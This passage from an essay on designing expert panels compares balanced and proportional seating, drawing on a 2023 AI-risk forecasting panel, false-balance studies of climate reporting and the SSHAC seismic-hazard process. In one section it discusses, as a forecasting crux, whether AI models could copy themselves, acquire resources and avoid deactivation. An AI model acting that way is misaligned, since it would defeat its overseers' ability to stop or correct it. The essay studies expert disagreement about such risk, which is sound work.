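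This is good evidence that each side was heard, but weaker evidence of deep understanding, since a person can repeat an opponent's argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Seven skeptics and six concerned members said they were satisfied with the other group, but some members still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

The search for cruxes showed that the next few years might settle little. The best shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

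One pair of opponents, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, shows what an answer would be worth. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%. Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found these abilities, Blake would rise only to 0.22% and Yael would rise to 30.5%, which would widen the gap to about 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, leaving a gap of 19.2 points. Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael thought it 31.5% likely, which the researchers combined into a joint figure of 22.2%. The gap that the pair should expect in 2030 is therefore

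0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

or one point less than before. The researchers' own measure of disagreement, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at 5.35%. This was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, and it would still leave about 95% of the disagreement between Blake and Yael in place. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if the tests find nothing.

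Another question would probably drive the camps further apart. It was whether at least three of five prominent researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, would halve their risk estimates by 2030. If they did, the median concerned member's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each camp gives most weight to the opinions of people like its own members, so when one camp's authorities change their minds, the other camp may not change its estimates much.

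The members agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned members. They were also fairly close on the chance that AI will cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a steep fall in well-being within the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The concerned members put most of that risk before 2100, whereas the skeptics spread it over the whole period. The median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

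An official could use an explanation of why the camps disagree more easily than two percentages alone. Both camps largely accept that AI will become powerful, but they disagree about how soon it could become dangerous, whether it would develop goals that lead it to kill everyone, and whether society would respond in time. Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the gap to different starting assumptions. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned members started from the fact that many animal species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

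With 11 people on each side, the organisers could also see disagreements inside the camps. They asked whether world output growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. Six concerned members thought less likely, and five thought more likely. Some forecasters saw such growth as a sign that people had managed to control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

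Giving the concerned camp only a few seats might have hidden this split. If a panel had filled two seats at random from these 11 people, there would have been a 45% chance that both took the same side on the growth question, since 25 of the 55 possible pairs do (15 on one side and 10 on the other).

The study is a good example of what a balanced panel can do, but it didn't compare a balanced panel with a proportional one. The organisers also provided eight weeks, moderators, paid time and a structured search for cruxes. A panel of 14 and 8 with the same support might have mapped the disagreement just as well.

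### An empty middle

The recruitment thresholds left out many people an outsider might most want to hear from. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave extinction a 3% chance, which was too high for the skeptic group and probably too low for the concerned one. The median respondent in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave 5%, which would also have fallen between the two. A panel with equal numbers from the two ends can therefore leave out the typical expert.

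People in the middle may also have something distinctive to say. They might, for example, accept that advanced AI could develop dangerous goals but expect governments to respond well. By combining parts of both cases, they could help the others work out which parts matter most. The organisers gave up that help for a sharper contrast.

The sorting into camps was also imperfect. At least one person in the concerned group started with an estimate of only 4%, although the organisers had expected its members to exceed 10%. By the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, much closer to each other than to their own camps' medians.

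These gaps in the middle would have made a combined figure very fragile. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the camps separately. A plain average of all 22 members would have been about 14.5% at the start and 12.1% at the end. The median would have been 3.5% at the start, halfway between the highest skeptic and the lowest concerned member, and 2.2% at the end. On a balanced panel whose camps don't overlap, the median depends entirely on the two people nearest the dividing line. The other 20 members here could have doubled or halved their estimates without changing it, as long as nobody crossed that line.

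Many of the skeptics described themselves as worried about AI, so the word "skeptic" could also mislead readers into seeing the panel as 11 opponents and 11 supporters of action on AI. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high. The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned members to list the need for caution about extreme dangers, even improbable ones, among the best arguments for concern.

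The camps differed in background as well as in their estimates. Most skeptics were generalist forecasters, while the concerned members were specialists in AI risk or researchers who knew the field. Some of their apparent disagreement about AI may therefore be about forecasting, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument that nobody can yet check. More domain experts among the skeptics, and more superforecasters among the concerned, would have helped to separate disagreements about AI from those about forecasting.

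Equal numbers also leave the organiser to decide who speaks for each side. The institute chose the skeptics from its own tournament, and the search for their opponents began with the funder's staff. These were sensible places to look for able people, but different referrals might have produced a different "best case" for concern. One remedy is to let each camp nominate its own members, and perhaps to ask others in the camp whether the panel missed an important argument.

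### Rival authors look for common ground

Later exchanges have used a simpler format, in which people with opposing views respond to each other directly. The two sides came from widely read works published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change like that which followed electricity or the internet.

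Members of the two teams first debated in pairs. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply from the *AI 2027* side, lists three such debates and calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic". The *AI 2027* side expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks this would overturn the other team's assumptions about what AI can't do. The other team also saw little room for compromise. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find, and another on why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

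They had more success when they set aside the distant future. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the two teams rewrote until everyone was satisfied. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

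The statement lists 11 points of agreement. Both teams say that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI systems with human values, that current systems should not have autonomous control of critical infrastructure, that developers should face independent audits, and that a rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous. The teams still disagree about the long term. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

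Agreement between opponents is more useful to a policymaker than agreement within one camp, because the two camps rely on different assumptions. A rule that both support is less likely to depend on one disputed forecast. But Kapoor and colleagues reached some of their agreement by making claims so weak that people with very different probabilities in mind could accept them. They say it is "possible" that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

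When the organisers of the 2023 panel asked for numbers, the median concerned member gave a 25% chance that testers would find the dangerous abilities in the METR question by the end of 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. Both could have signed a statement that the finding was possible but unlikely, which would have hidden the gap between them.

Rivals can also make the same mistake. In their joint statement, the two teams predict that AI systems will probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If both have underestimated the pace of progress, their agreement will have made the error more convincing.

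Boeree's *anti debate daniel kokotajlo and dean ball on ai policy* describes another experiment, in which Kokotajlo and Ball first held a conventional debate over whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to markets and company leaders. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, attack their own arguments and look for a solution that drew on both views. An organiser could add the same steps to the paired calls of a larger panel. Neither this exchange nor the joint statement was meant to produce a combined probability, so nobody had to decide how much weight each side deserved.

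## The false-balance objection to equal seats

The organisers of the 2023 panel of 11 skeptics and 11 concerned members learned a good deal about why the two camps disagree. But someone who reads only a short news story about such a panel may conclude that AI experts are evenly split. If most experts hold one of the two views, the equal seats have misled that reader, a problem critics call false balance. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) defines false balance as portraying the parties to a disagreement as having comparable epistemic standing (roughly, how well placed they are to know the answer) when they do not.

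Equal seats also reward a small group for presenting itself as a side. A group with 2% of the field gets 2% of the seats on a proportional panel, but half the seats on a balanced panel if the organiser accepts it as one of two camps. A camp can gain more seats by dividing. Suppose a panel of twelve has six optimists who put the risk at 1% and six pessimists who put it at 20%, for an average of 10.5%. If the pessimists persuade the organiser that people who fear accidents and people who fear misuse are separate camps, each of the three camps gets four seats. Eight of the twelve members are then pessimists, and the average rises to 13.7%. If the optimists divide instead, the average falls to 7.3%.

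### Equal attention in climate reporting

The objection comes from the study of journalism, and its standard example is climate change. For *Balance as bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff searched four leading American newspapers for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and read every sixth story in order of date, a sample of 636. They compared the coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations-sponsored body that assesses climate science.

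In Boykoff and Boykoff's sample, 340 stories dealt with whether people were contributing to global warming. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations could explain the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% presented only the case for a human contribution, and 6% stressed doubts about it.

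Coverage became more balanced as scientists became more confident. In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human contribution to warming. From 1990 balanced accounts were common, which Boykoff and Boykoff attribute to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of influential skeptics. They also describe an industry plan, leaked in 1998, to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The plan had a reasonable chance of working, because when reporters give each side equal attention, a few quotable scientists are enough to get their view equal coverage.

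A second result is harder to interpret. Of 367 stories about how to respond to climate change, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that reporters misdescribed the science, but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. Scientists agree strongly on some aspects of climate change and argue about others. The same is true of AI, so equal seats might mislead people on some questions and be fair on others.

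Boykoff and Boykoff counted newspaper stories but didn't test how readers interpreted them. Finding out whether equal treatment gives people a false picture of expert opinion requires experiments.

### Readers who know the true count

An organiser might hope to solve the problem by publishing the field's actual split beside the panel's results. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough, using real answers from a standing panel of American economists. Each of 393 people saw one economic statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some, chosen at random, also read one comment from an economist on each side, with each comment's side labelled.

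Two of the four statements had strong support. For example, 93% of the economists agreed, and 2% disagreed, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards. The other two divided the panel. On the one about the effect of a higher minimum wage on jobs, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. On the statements with strong support, people who read the paired comments saw less agreement among the economists and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the divisive statements, the comments made little difference.

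The distortion was modest. When Koehler asked people how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no statistically significant effect on how well people told the two kinds of statement apart. The comments seem to have changed people's general impression of agreement more than their numerical estimates.

Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films, and some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. In the first experiment, those who read the excerpts gave acclaimed films an average score of 88.4 out of 100, against 90.0 from those who saw only the counts. In the third, Koehler had people rate each excerpt before scoring the film, and the gap widened, with averages of 84.0 and 88.9. A panel report that quotes its members at length may therefore weaken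 the effect of any figures it prints about the field.

Koehler acknowledges that earlier studies had produced mixed results. In one, adding a dissenting expert's comment to a news article did not reliably change readers' sense of how certain the science was.

### Repairing the impression

Two later studies of climate reporting suggest that stating expert opinion plainly helps a lot. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) recruited 714 Americans and showed most of them a mock news article in which mainstream and contrarian climate scientists each made their case. Some participants first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while others first read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Everyone then estimated how much scientists agreed.

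| What people read | Average estimate of scientists' agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| The two-sided article | 63.5% |
| An explanation of false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| The 97% figure, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the explanation and the figure, then the article | 83.9% |

The article lowered the average estimate by 5.4 percentage points, but had no statistically significant effect on people's acceptance of human-caused warming or support for climate policy. People who read nothing already underestimated the true figure by about 28 points, so the article added little to the existing error. Stating the figure before the article had a much larger effect, raising the average estimate by 22.6 points compared with the article alone.

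In *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022), Imundo and Rapp ran three experiments with contrarian claims about climate change. People who read these claims thought there was less agreement among experts, even when the claims appeared with a mainstream view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

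This is compatible with Koehler's results because the comparisons differ. All his participants knew the true split, and he measured the effect the paired comments still had. Imundo and Rapp measured the effect of learning about a consensus that people might have underestimated. A statement of the consensus can correct most of a false impression and still leave some of it.

### Five against one

Unlike these experiments, *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) varied how many panelists took each side. Its three experiments had 887 participants, nearly all of them students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion with six guests. In one version, three guests defended the vaccine and three attacked it. In the other,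 five defended it and one attacked it, roughly as on a proportional panel in a field where most experts agree.

The attacks made students less favourable to the vaccine in every experiment, and Schmid and colleagues found no evidence that the 5-to-1 panel limited the damage. The first experiment, with 101 students, gave weak evidence that outnumbering the attacker may have helped if a defender answered the attack, but two larger experiments, with 390 and 396 students, didn't confirm this. In the last experiment all six guests spoke, which made the majority obvious. About four in five students in the larger experiments could recall how many guests were on each side, which suggests that they noticed the imbalance but gave it little weight.

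A good rebuttal did reduce the damage. A short text explaining false balance, shown before the programme, also helped, but only slightly and not on every measure.

This is a problem for anyone who proposes proportional seats as the cure for false balance. But the experiments have limits. Schmid and colleagues asked students what they thought of the vaccine, but not how they thought experts in general were divided on it. A 5-to-1 panel might give students a more accurate picture of expert opinion without changing their view of the vaccine. All the vaccine's defenders also worked for the same agency, so viewers may have treated them as a single source.

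### Whether the objection applies to AI

Equal seats give a false picture of opinion only if opinion is lopsided. One of Koehler's questions offers a rough measure of the error. He asked people how likely it was that two experts chosen at random would share the same view. Someone who takes a balanced panel for a miniature of the field will say 50%. If the field splits 97 to 3, the right answer is

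0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%.

The figure is 68% for a field that splits 80 to 20 and 52% for one that splits 60 to 40, so in the second case the reader is almost right.

Surveys put the share of pessimists about AI between 17% and 58%, depending on who answers and what counts as pessimism. None of these results shows agreement close to that among climate scientists. At the lower end, equal seats would still mislead readers quite badly, and an organiser would need to say so. Near the middle, equal seats would do little harm, as was the case with Koehler's paired comments on the minimum wage.

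The objection could also rest on lopsided evidence, even if experts divide evenly. Terzian gives the example of a person who inherits an unsigned painting and finds that the only two experts available disagree about who painted it. If nothing suggests that either expert is less reliable, the disagreement is a good reason to withhold judgment. Withholding judgment would be a mistake if one expert relied on a method that most art historians reject.

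AI catastrophe looks more like the first case. Nobody can observe the outcome in advance, and the 2023 panel found no question whose answer was likely to settle much of the dispute by 2030. An official who hears competent people disagree about the danger can reasonably conclude that the question is open.

Expert opinion can be more one-sided on narrower questions. In Field's survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A panel with equal numbers for and against that statement would exaggerate the opposition to it, even if equal seats were fair for a panel on the probability of extinction.

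Some people in each camp treat their opponents as a fringe. Critics of the pessimists point to their ties with effective altruism, and critics of the optimists point to a lack of expertise in machine learning. An organiser can check some of these claims by reading candidates' publications and seeing whether they can state the opposing case.

Cook and colleagues describe the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the consensus on global warming. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it. The AI dispute is different because some researchers who publish at the leading AI venues give high estimates of the risk and others give low ones. A candidate's position on the risk is therefore poor evidence that they are a crank.

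Both camps on a panel may still be unusual, as they were in 2023, when the recruitment thresholds excluded the typical AI researcher. Equal seats could then give readers the false impression that the field is polarised, with hardly anyone between the two camps. This is a different error from making the field look evenly divided.

### Panels and news reports

A defender of equal seats can answer that an expert panel differs from a news report. Terzian's main example is a 2018 debate on BBC Radio Cambridgeshire between supporters of "the two sides" of the question "Is climate change real?" The wording made the matter seem open, and listeners had little other information. The organiser of an AI panel can ask for probabilities instead of a yes or no, publish the reasons for choosing each member, and reweight the estimates to match the balance of views in the field.

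These advantages don't remove the problem. Koehler told his readers how he had chosen the comments, but the comments still affected them. Reweighting corrects the average but doesn't change the list of members or the quotations in the report. Many people will also learn of the panel through a headline or a short article that leaves out the method.

False balance can also occur outside journalism. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* finds it in the legal case over a proposed coal mine in Cumbria, north-west England. Supporters of the mine claimed that it would be good for the climate, which created a two-sided debate that the evidence didn't justify.

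Terzian adds that an invitation from a respected institution is itself a reason to think a speaker credible, and that the institution can't easily undo this effect. If the BBC gives someone a platform and then warns listeners not to trust them, it undermines its own judgment. An organiser who seats people they consider incompetent, hoping to adjust the weight given to their views later, has the same problem. An organiser who considers both camps competent doesn't, because the credibility that the seats confer is deserved.

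### When the majority looks like settled knowledge

Proportional seats can mislead people in the opposite direction. If ten of twelve members are optimists, an outsider may think the field has established their view, when it may be an assumption the optimists have never examined.

David Rapp, one of the researchers behind *When Fairness Is Flawed*, compares a consensus to medical advice in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder to* (2022). If 99 doctors said you needed surgery to save your life and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99. The comparison works because we assume the doctors have examined the patient. The 97% figure for climate change likewise counts scientists who publish on the climate. A majority among AI researchers shows what people who build AI tend to think, but few of those surveyed in 2023 had a particular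 interest in what smarter-than-human machines would do to society.

Koehler's film experiments offer some evidence that quoting two members of the majority can make a field look more united than its own figures suggest, just as quoting one member from each side can make it look more divided. In the third experiment, people who had only the counts rated the critics' perceived agreement at 3.63 on average. The average was 4.48 among people who also read excerpts from two typical reviews, and 2.53 among those who read excerpts from the best and worst reviews instead.

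The two errors would also push the public in different directions on AI than on climate change. Equal attention to climate skeptics made the danger look less certain than it was. If pessimists about AI are a minority, equal seats make the danger look more widely accepted than it is, and proportional seats may make people complacent. An organiser who cares mainly about avoiding complacency might still choose equal seats, but should not present the panel as representative of the field.

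### Publishing the split

The experiments give the most support to a simple remedy, telling readers how expert opinion divides. Koehler found that this can leave some distortion, while Cook and colleagues, and Imundo and Rapp, found that it can repair much of the damage. It may not matter much whether readers get this information before or after the opposing views. Cook and colleagues gave the figure before the two-sided article, Imundo and Rapp gave their statement afterwards, and Koehler found no significant difference in perceived agreement whether his percentages came before or after the comments.

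The statement doesn't need a page to itself. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested one placed inside an ordinary news article, in an experiment with 1,048 people, and found that it raised their perception of consensus. An AI panel could therefore put the split in the summary and the press release, where journalists will see it, instead of in an appendix on methods. The notice might read:

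> Half of our members think the risk is low and half think it is high. We chose equal numbers so that several people would defend each view. The field may not be evenly split. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

Organisers should be careful when stating how the field divides. People who read the 97% figure in Cook and colleagues' experiment moved a long way towards it, and they would presumably have moved towards a wrong figure too. Because the count of pessimists changes with the question, an organiser should give the survey's wording and date, and preferably a second result that points the other way. If no survey covers the panel's question, the organiser should say that nobody knows how the field divides.

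A general warning about false balance is less suitable for AI than for vaccines. It helped the students who watched an attack on a recommended vaccine, where one side had the evidence. On a disputed question, the same warning could lead readers to dismiss whichever camp they already considered fringe. Rebuttals carry less of that risk because they give readers a reason to doubt a particular claim without discrediting the rest of the camp's case. An organiser can ask each camp to answer the other's main arguments in writing and print each answer beside the argument it addresses, whether the panel is split six to six or ten to two.

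## The seismic-hazard alternative: covering every defensible interpretation

Proportional and balanced panels both start from a count of people. Specialists who assess earthquake hazards at nuclear sites once similarly gave every expert an equal say. The results were bad enough that they wrote a new procedure, the SSHAC process.

### Two studies of the same nuclear sites

In the 1980s, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Commission also recommended that the power industry run an independent study. A group of utilities hired the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose study covered 56 of the same sites.

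Large earthquakes are rare in this region, so both studies depended on expert judgment. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes Livermore's method. Eleven seismicity experts mapped the zones where earthquakes start and estimated how often each zone produces earthquakes of each size. Five ground-motion experts supplied models of how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. Livermore paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert and ran simulations using each of the 55 pairs' answers. Each run produced a hazard curve, which shows the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed any given strength. EPRI had six teams of geoscientists map the zones and estimate earthquake rates, and its own analysts combined the ground-motion models.

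A study like Livermore's produces many curves for each site, which can be summarised with a mean or a median. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean curves differed significantly at most sites, but the medians differed much less. The gap mattered for policy, and several follow-up studies did not fully explain it.

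The best account of the dispute is in the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), a standard for the department's own sites. The department's working group found that the main difference between the two studies was in how they had assessed the experts' uncertainty. Some of the same experts had taken part in both studies, and the two sets of inputs generally overlapped. The utilities had an interest in low figures, but the evidence points to a cause of the gap other than who paid.

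### Expert 5

One of Livermore's ground-motion experts, whom the standard identifies only as Expert 5, accounted for most of the gap between the medians. The Department of Energy used each study's median curve for each site to find the probability of shaking stronger than 0.20g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. It then divided Livermore's probability by EPRI's, with and without Expert 5.

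| Sites | Median ratio, with Expert 5 | Median ratio, without | Mean ratio, with Expert 5 | Mean ratio, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| All sites except the Gulf Coast | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.22 |

At the typical nuclear site, Livermore's figure was 67% higher than EPRI's with Expert 5 and only 6% higher without him. The mean ratios are larger because the two studies disagreed much more at some sites than at others. Removing Expert 5 reduced that variation but didn't eliminate it. The disagreement was largest at soil sites, probably because the studies made different assumptions about how soft ground changes the shaking.

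Expert 5 explains less of the difference in uncertainty between the studies. The Department of Energy compared each study's 85th-percentile curve, which lies above 85% of the others, with its median. At 0.20g, the ratio of the two was about 3.5 in EPRI's study and 11.2 in Livermore's. Without Expert 5, Livermore's ratio fell to 7.2, still about twice EPRI's.

Expert 5's model combined a Californian relationship between an earthquake's intensity and the measured ground motion with eastern data on how intensity fades with distance. Risk Engineering, a consulting firm, objected that the Californian relationship might not hold in the East, where shaking differs in frequency, duration and wave type. The Department of Energy reports that the firm also found the model generally disagreed with eastern records and recommended leaving Expert 5 out. A poor fit to one earthquake would not have been enough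 reason to exclude him, since none of the models matched the records of the 1988 Saguenay earthquake at every distance from 40 to 200 kilometres.

The Department of Energy nearly kept his results for a different reason. One draft of the standard included them because their "conservative bias" would make engineering decisions safer until better studies arrived. A reviewer, whose comments the department printed with the standard, objected that including them raised the design figure by about 25% to 40%. Engineers already add caution at many later steps, so these additions would accumulate. The reviewer wanted the department to estimate the hazard without deliberate bias and then test how much its decisions depended on the estimate.

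The final standard followed that advice. The Department of Energy told its sites to use the median curves from both studies, with Expert 5 removed from Livermore's. By then the department also knew that Expert 5 had changed his model. An organiser of an AI panel may also be tempted to keep an extreme pessimist to be safe. The reviewer's argument applies here too, because readers who want extra caution can add it later, but they can't easily remove caution that the organiser has hidden in the estimate.

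### Extreme curves and badly posed questions

Removing one expert could not repair Livermore's mean. For the Savannah River nuclear site, the laboratory had 2,750 curves, or 50 for each pair of experts. Another consulting firm, Jack Benjamin and Associates, found that the highest 21 curves, fewer than 1% of the total, supplied about half of the mean. The highest curve of all implied a one in 7.6 chance, every year, of shaking above 0.25g. Its contribution to the mean at that level was

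(1 ÷ 7.6) ÷ 2,750 ≈ 1 in 20,900.

One of the 2,750 curves put the probability at one in 7.6 a year, which looked far too high for a region with so few damaging earthquakes in its history. Even if the other 2,749 curves had all put it at zero, the mean would still have been one in 20,900 a year.

The seismicity experts had contributed implausible figures as well. One allowed that earthquakes above magnitude 5 near Charleston, South Carolina, might occur every 20 days or every 2,290 years. The longer interval is about 42,000 times the shorter one, which is implausible because residents would have noticed such frequent earthquakes. In EPRI's study, one team's estimate was too low because it hadn't fully accounted for past earthquakes near Savannah River, and Risk Engineering recommended dropping that team's input for the site, the Department of Energy notes. The firm was therefore willing to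 reject low estimates as well as high ones.

Livermore went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993 and found that its own questions had caused much of the trouble. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the formula

log N = a − b × m,

where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more in a given period, and a and b are constants for each zone. In the 1980s, Livermore had sent out questionnaires asking for a, b and the uncertainty in each. Small doubts about b turn into large doubts about big earthquakes. Suppose an expert is sure that a is 4 but thinks b could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0. At magnitude 4, the highest estimate of N is about 6 times the lowest. At magnitude 7, it is 25 times the lowest. An expert could fill in the questionnaire without noticing this.

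In the new round, staff interviewed each expert and asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes. They also showed the experts what their earlier answers had implied and how this compared with the historical record. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank greatly. Sobel reports that these changes, together with new ground-motion estimates, cut the mean probability of shaking above 0.20g by a factor of 5 to 30 and brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's.

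The way an organiser asks the question could also make AI experts appear further apart than they are. Someone who gives a probability for each of six steps towards a catastrophe may be surprised by the overall probability when the six are multiplied together. Before treating a gap as a real division between camps, an organiser can show members what their answers imply and let them reconsider.

### A poll of an informed community

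In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member committee, led by Robert Budnitz, that developed the SSHAC process. The committee chose not to look for errors in past studies. It concluded that seismic-hazard studies differed mainly because of how people ran them, and less because of the earth science. Its members complained that nobody had clear responsibility for the results of earlier studies, that experts had rarely met to challenge each other, and that analysts had often decided to weight experts equally before hearing them.

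Budnitz and colleagues said a study should represent "the composite distribution of views" in the relevant scientific community, which sounds like the goal of a proportional panel. They regarded an expert panel as a sample of that community, and the person who combines its judgments as a "pollster". A small panel would normally have all the problems of a small sample.

But they wanted to know what the community would think if all its members had seen the same data and gone through the same discussions as the panel. A survey of current beliefs can't show that, because most specialists haven't studied the site.

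The committee separated roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A proponent argues for one model. An evaluator listens to all the proponents, challenges them, and decides how much credence each model deserves. A resource expert supplies specific knowledge, such as a map of nearby faults. An integrator combines everything and takes responsibility for the result.

Budnitz and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bridge in southeastern Illinois. A geologist argues that traces in the Wabash Valley show that large earthquakes occurred there every 250 to 500 years. The integrator asks how the geologist identified and dated these earthquakes, what evidence shows they were large, and what other specialists think. In the simplest study, Level 1, the integrator relies mainly on published work. At Level 2 the integrator also contacts the proponents, and at Level 3 brings them together to debate.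 Level 4 adds a panel of evaluators led by a facilitator.

Each member of a Level 4 panel first gives a personal evaluation of the competing models, weighting each by the evidence for it, and then estimates how the informed community as a whole would weight them. An evaluator who prefers one model might still recognise that most well-informed colleagues would prefer another.

A made-up example shows what difference the roles make. Suppose that five experts discuss several models, and that only one of the five believes in model X. If each expert simply supplies a favourite model and everyone counts equally, X gets 20% of the weight. If all five act as evaluators, four of them might give X 2% and its author 30%, for an average of

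(4 × 2% + 30%) ÷ 5 = 7.6%.

When the experts estimate the informed community's view, the author might concede that X deserves only 5% while the others stay at 2%, which makes the average 2.6%. Each expert has an equal say in all three cases, but in the second and third they weigh the whole set of models.

This is why the committee accepted equal weights at the end of the process after criticising studies that had adopted them at the start. It considered them reasonable if the experts had shared their information, tested each other's arguments and acted as evaluators, and if the facilitator confirmed this afterwards. The committee thought a well-run discussion could usually achieve this. If equal weights would still misrepresent the community, the facilitator can set unequal ones, or combine the views by judgment when the experts find fixed numbers artificial. The study's sponsors added that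 they would rather reduce an outlier's weight than let one person's input drive the result.

The committee tried out the roles at its workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one. When they instead divided weight among all the models, their answers were "remarkably similar". That is encouraging for any field with rival camps, although these experts could compare the models with recorded earthquakes.

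### Doubts about the imagined poll

A National Research Council panel under the Committee on Seismology reviewed the new guidance. Its members liked the separation of roles and the workshops, but they wrote in the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* that they weren't sure experts could assess what the whole informed community thinks on every relevant issue.

A pollster can check a sample against an election result or a census, but nobody can check an estimate of the informed community's view, because most of its members will never receive the briefing. An evaluator may also assume that better-informed colleagues would come to share the evaluator's own opinion, in which case the estimate of the community's view adds little to that opinion.

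The reviewers also complained that the committee never supplied the details they had requested on how it drew its lessons from past studies. They thought some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified. They found the appendix on combining experts' opinions hard to follow and advised readers to treat its formulas as examples. They suggested that combining views by judgment might be at least as valid. They also expected the full procedure to be too expensive for almost anything but major critical facilities.

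### From people to interpretations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later changed the wording of the goal. Its *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) still has a section on the center, body and range of the "informed technical community". The equivalent section of its 2018 guidelines refers instead to "technically defensible interpretations". Budnitz and colleagues had already asked for the legitimate range of "technically supportable" interpretations, but they had tied that range to what a community would think.

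Under the new wording, an evaluator no longer has to guess what hundreds of absent colleagues think. Suppose the evaluators want to know the largest earthquake a fault could produce. The center might be magnitude 6.8, the best-supported value. The body might run from 6.5 to 7.1, where most credible estimates lie, and the range from 6.2 to 7.5, beyond which no estimate can be defended. An argument for 7.5 belongs in the study if it can be defended, even if only one geologist makes it.

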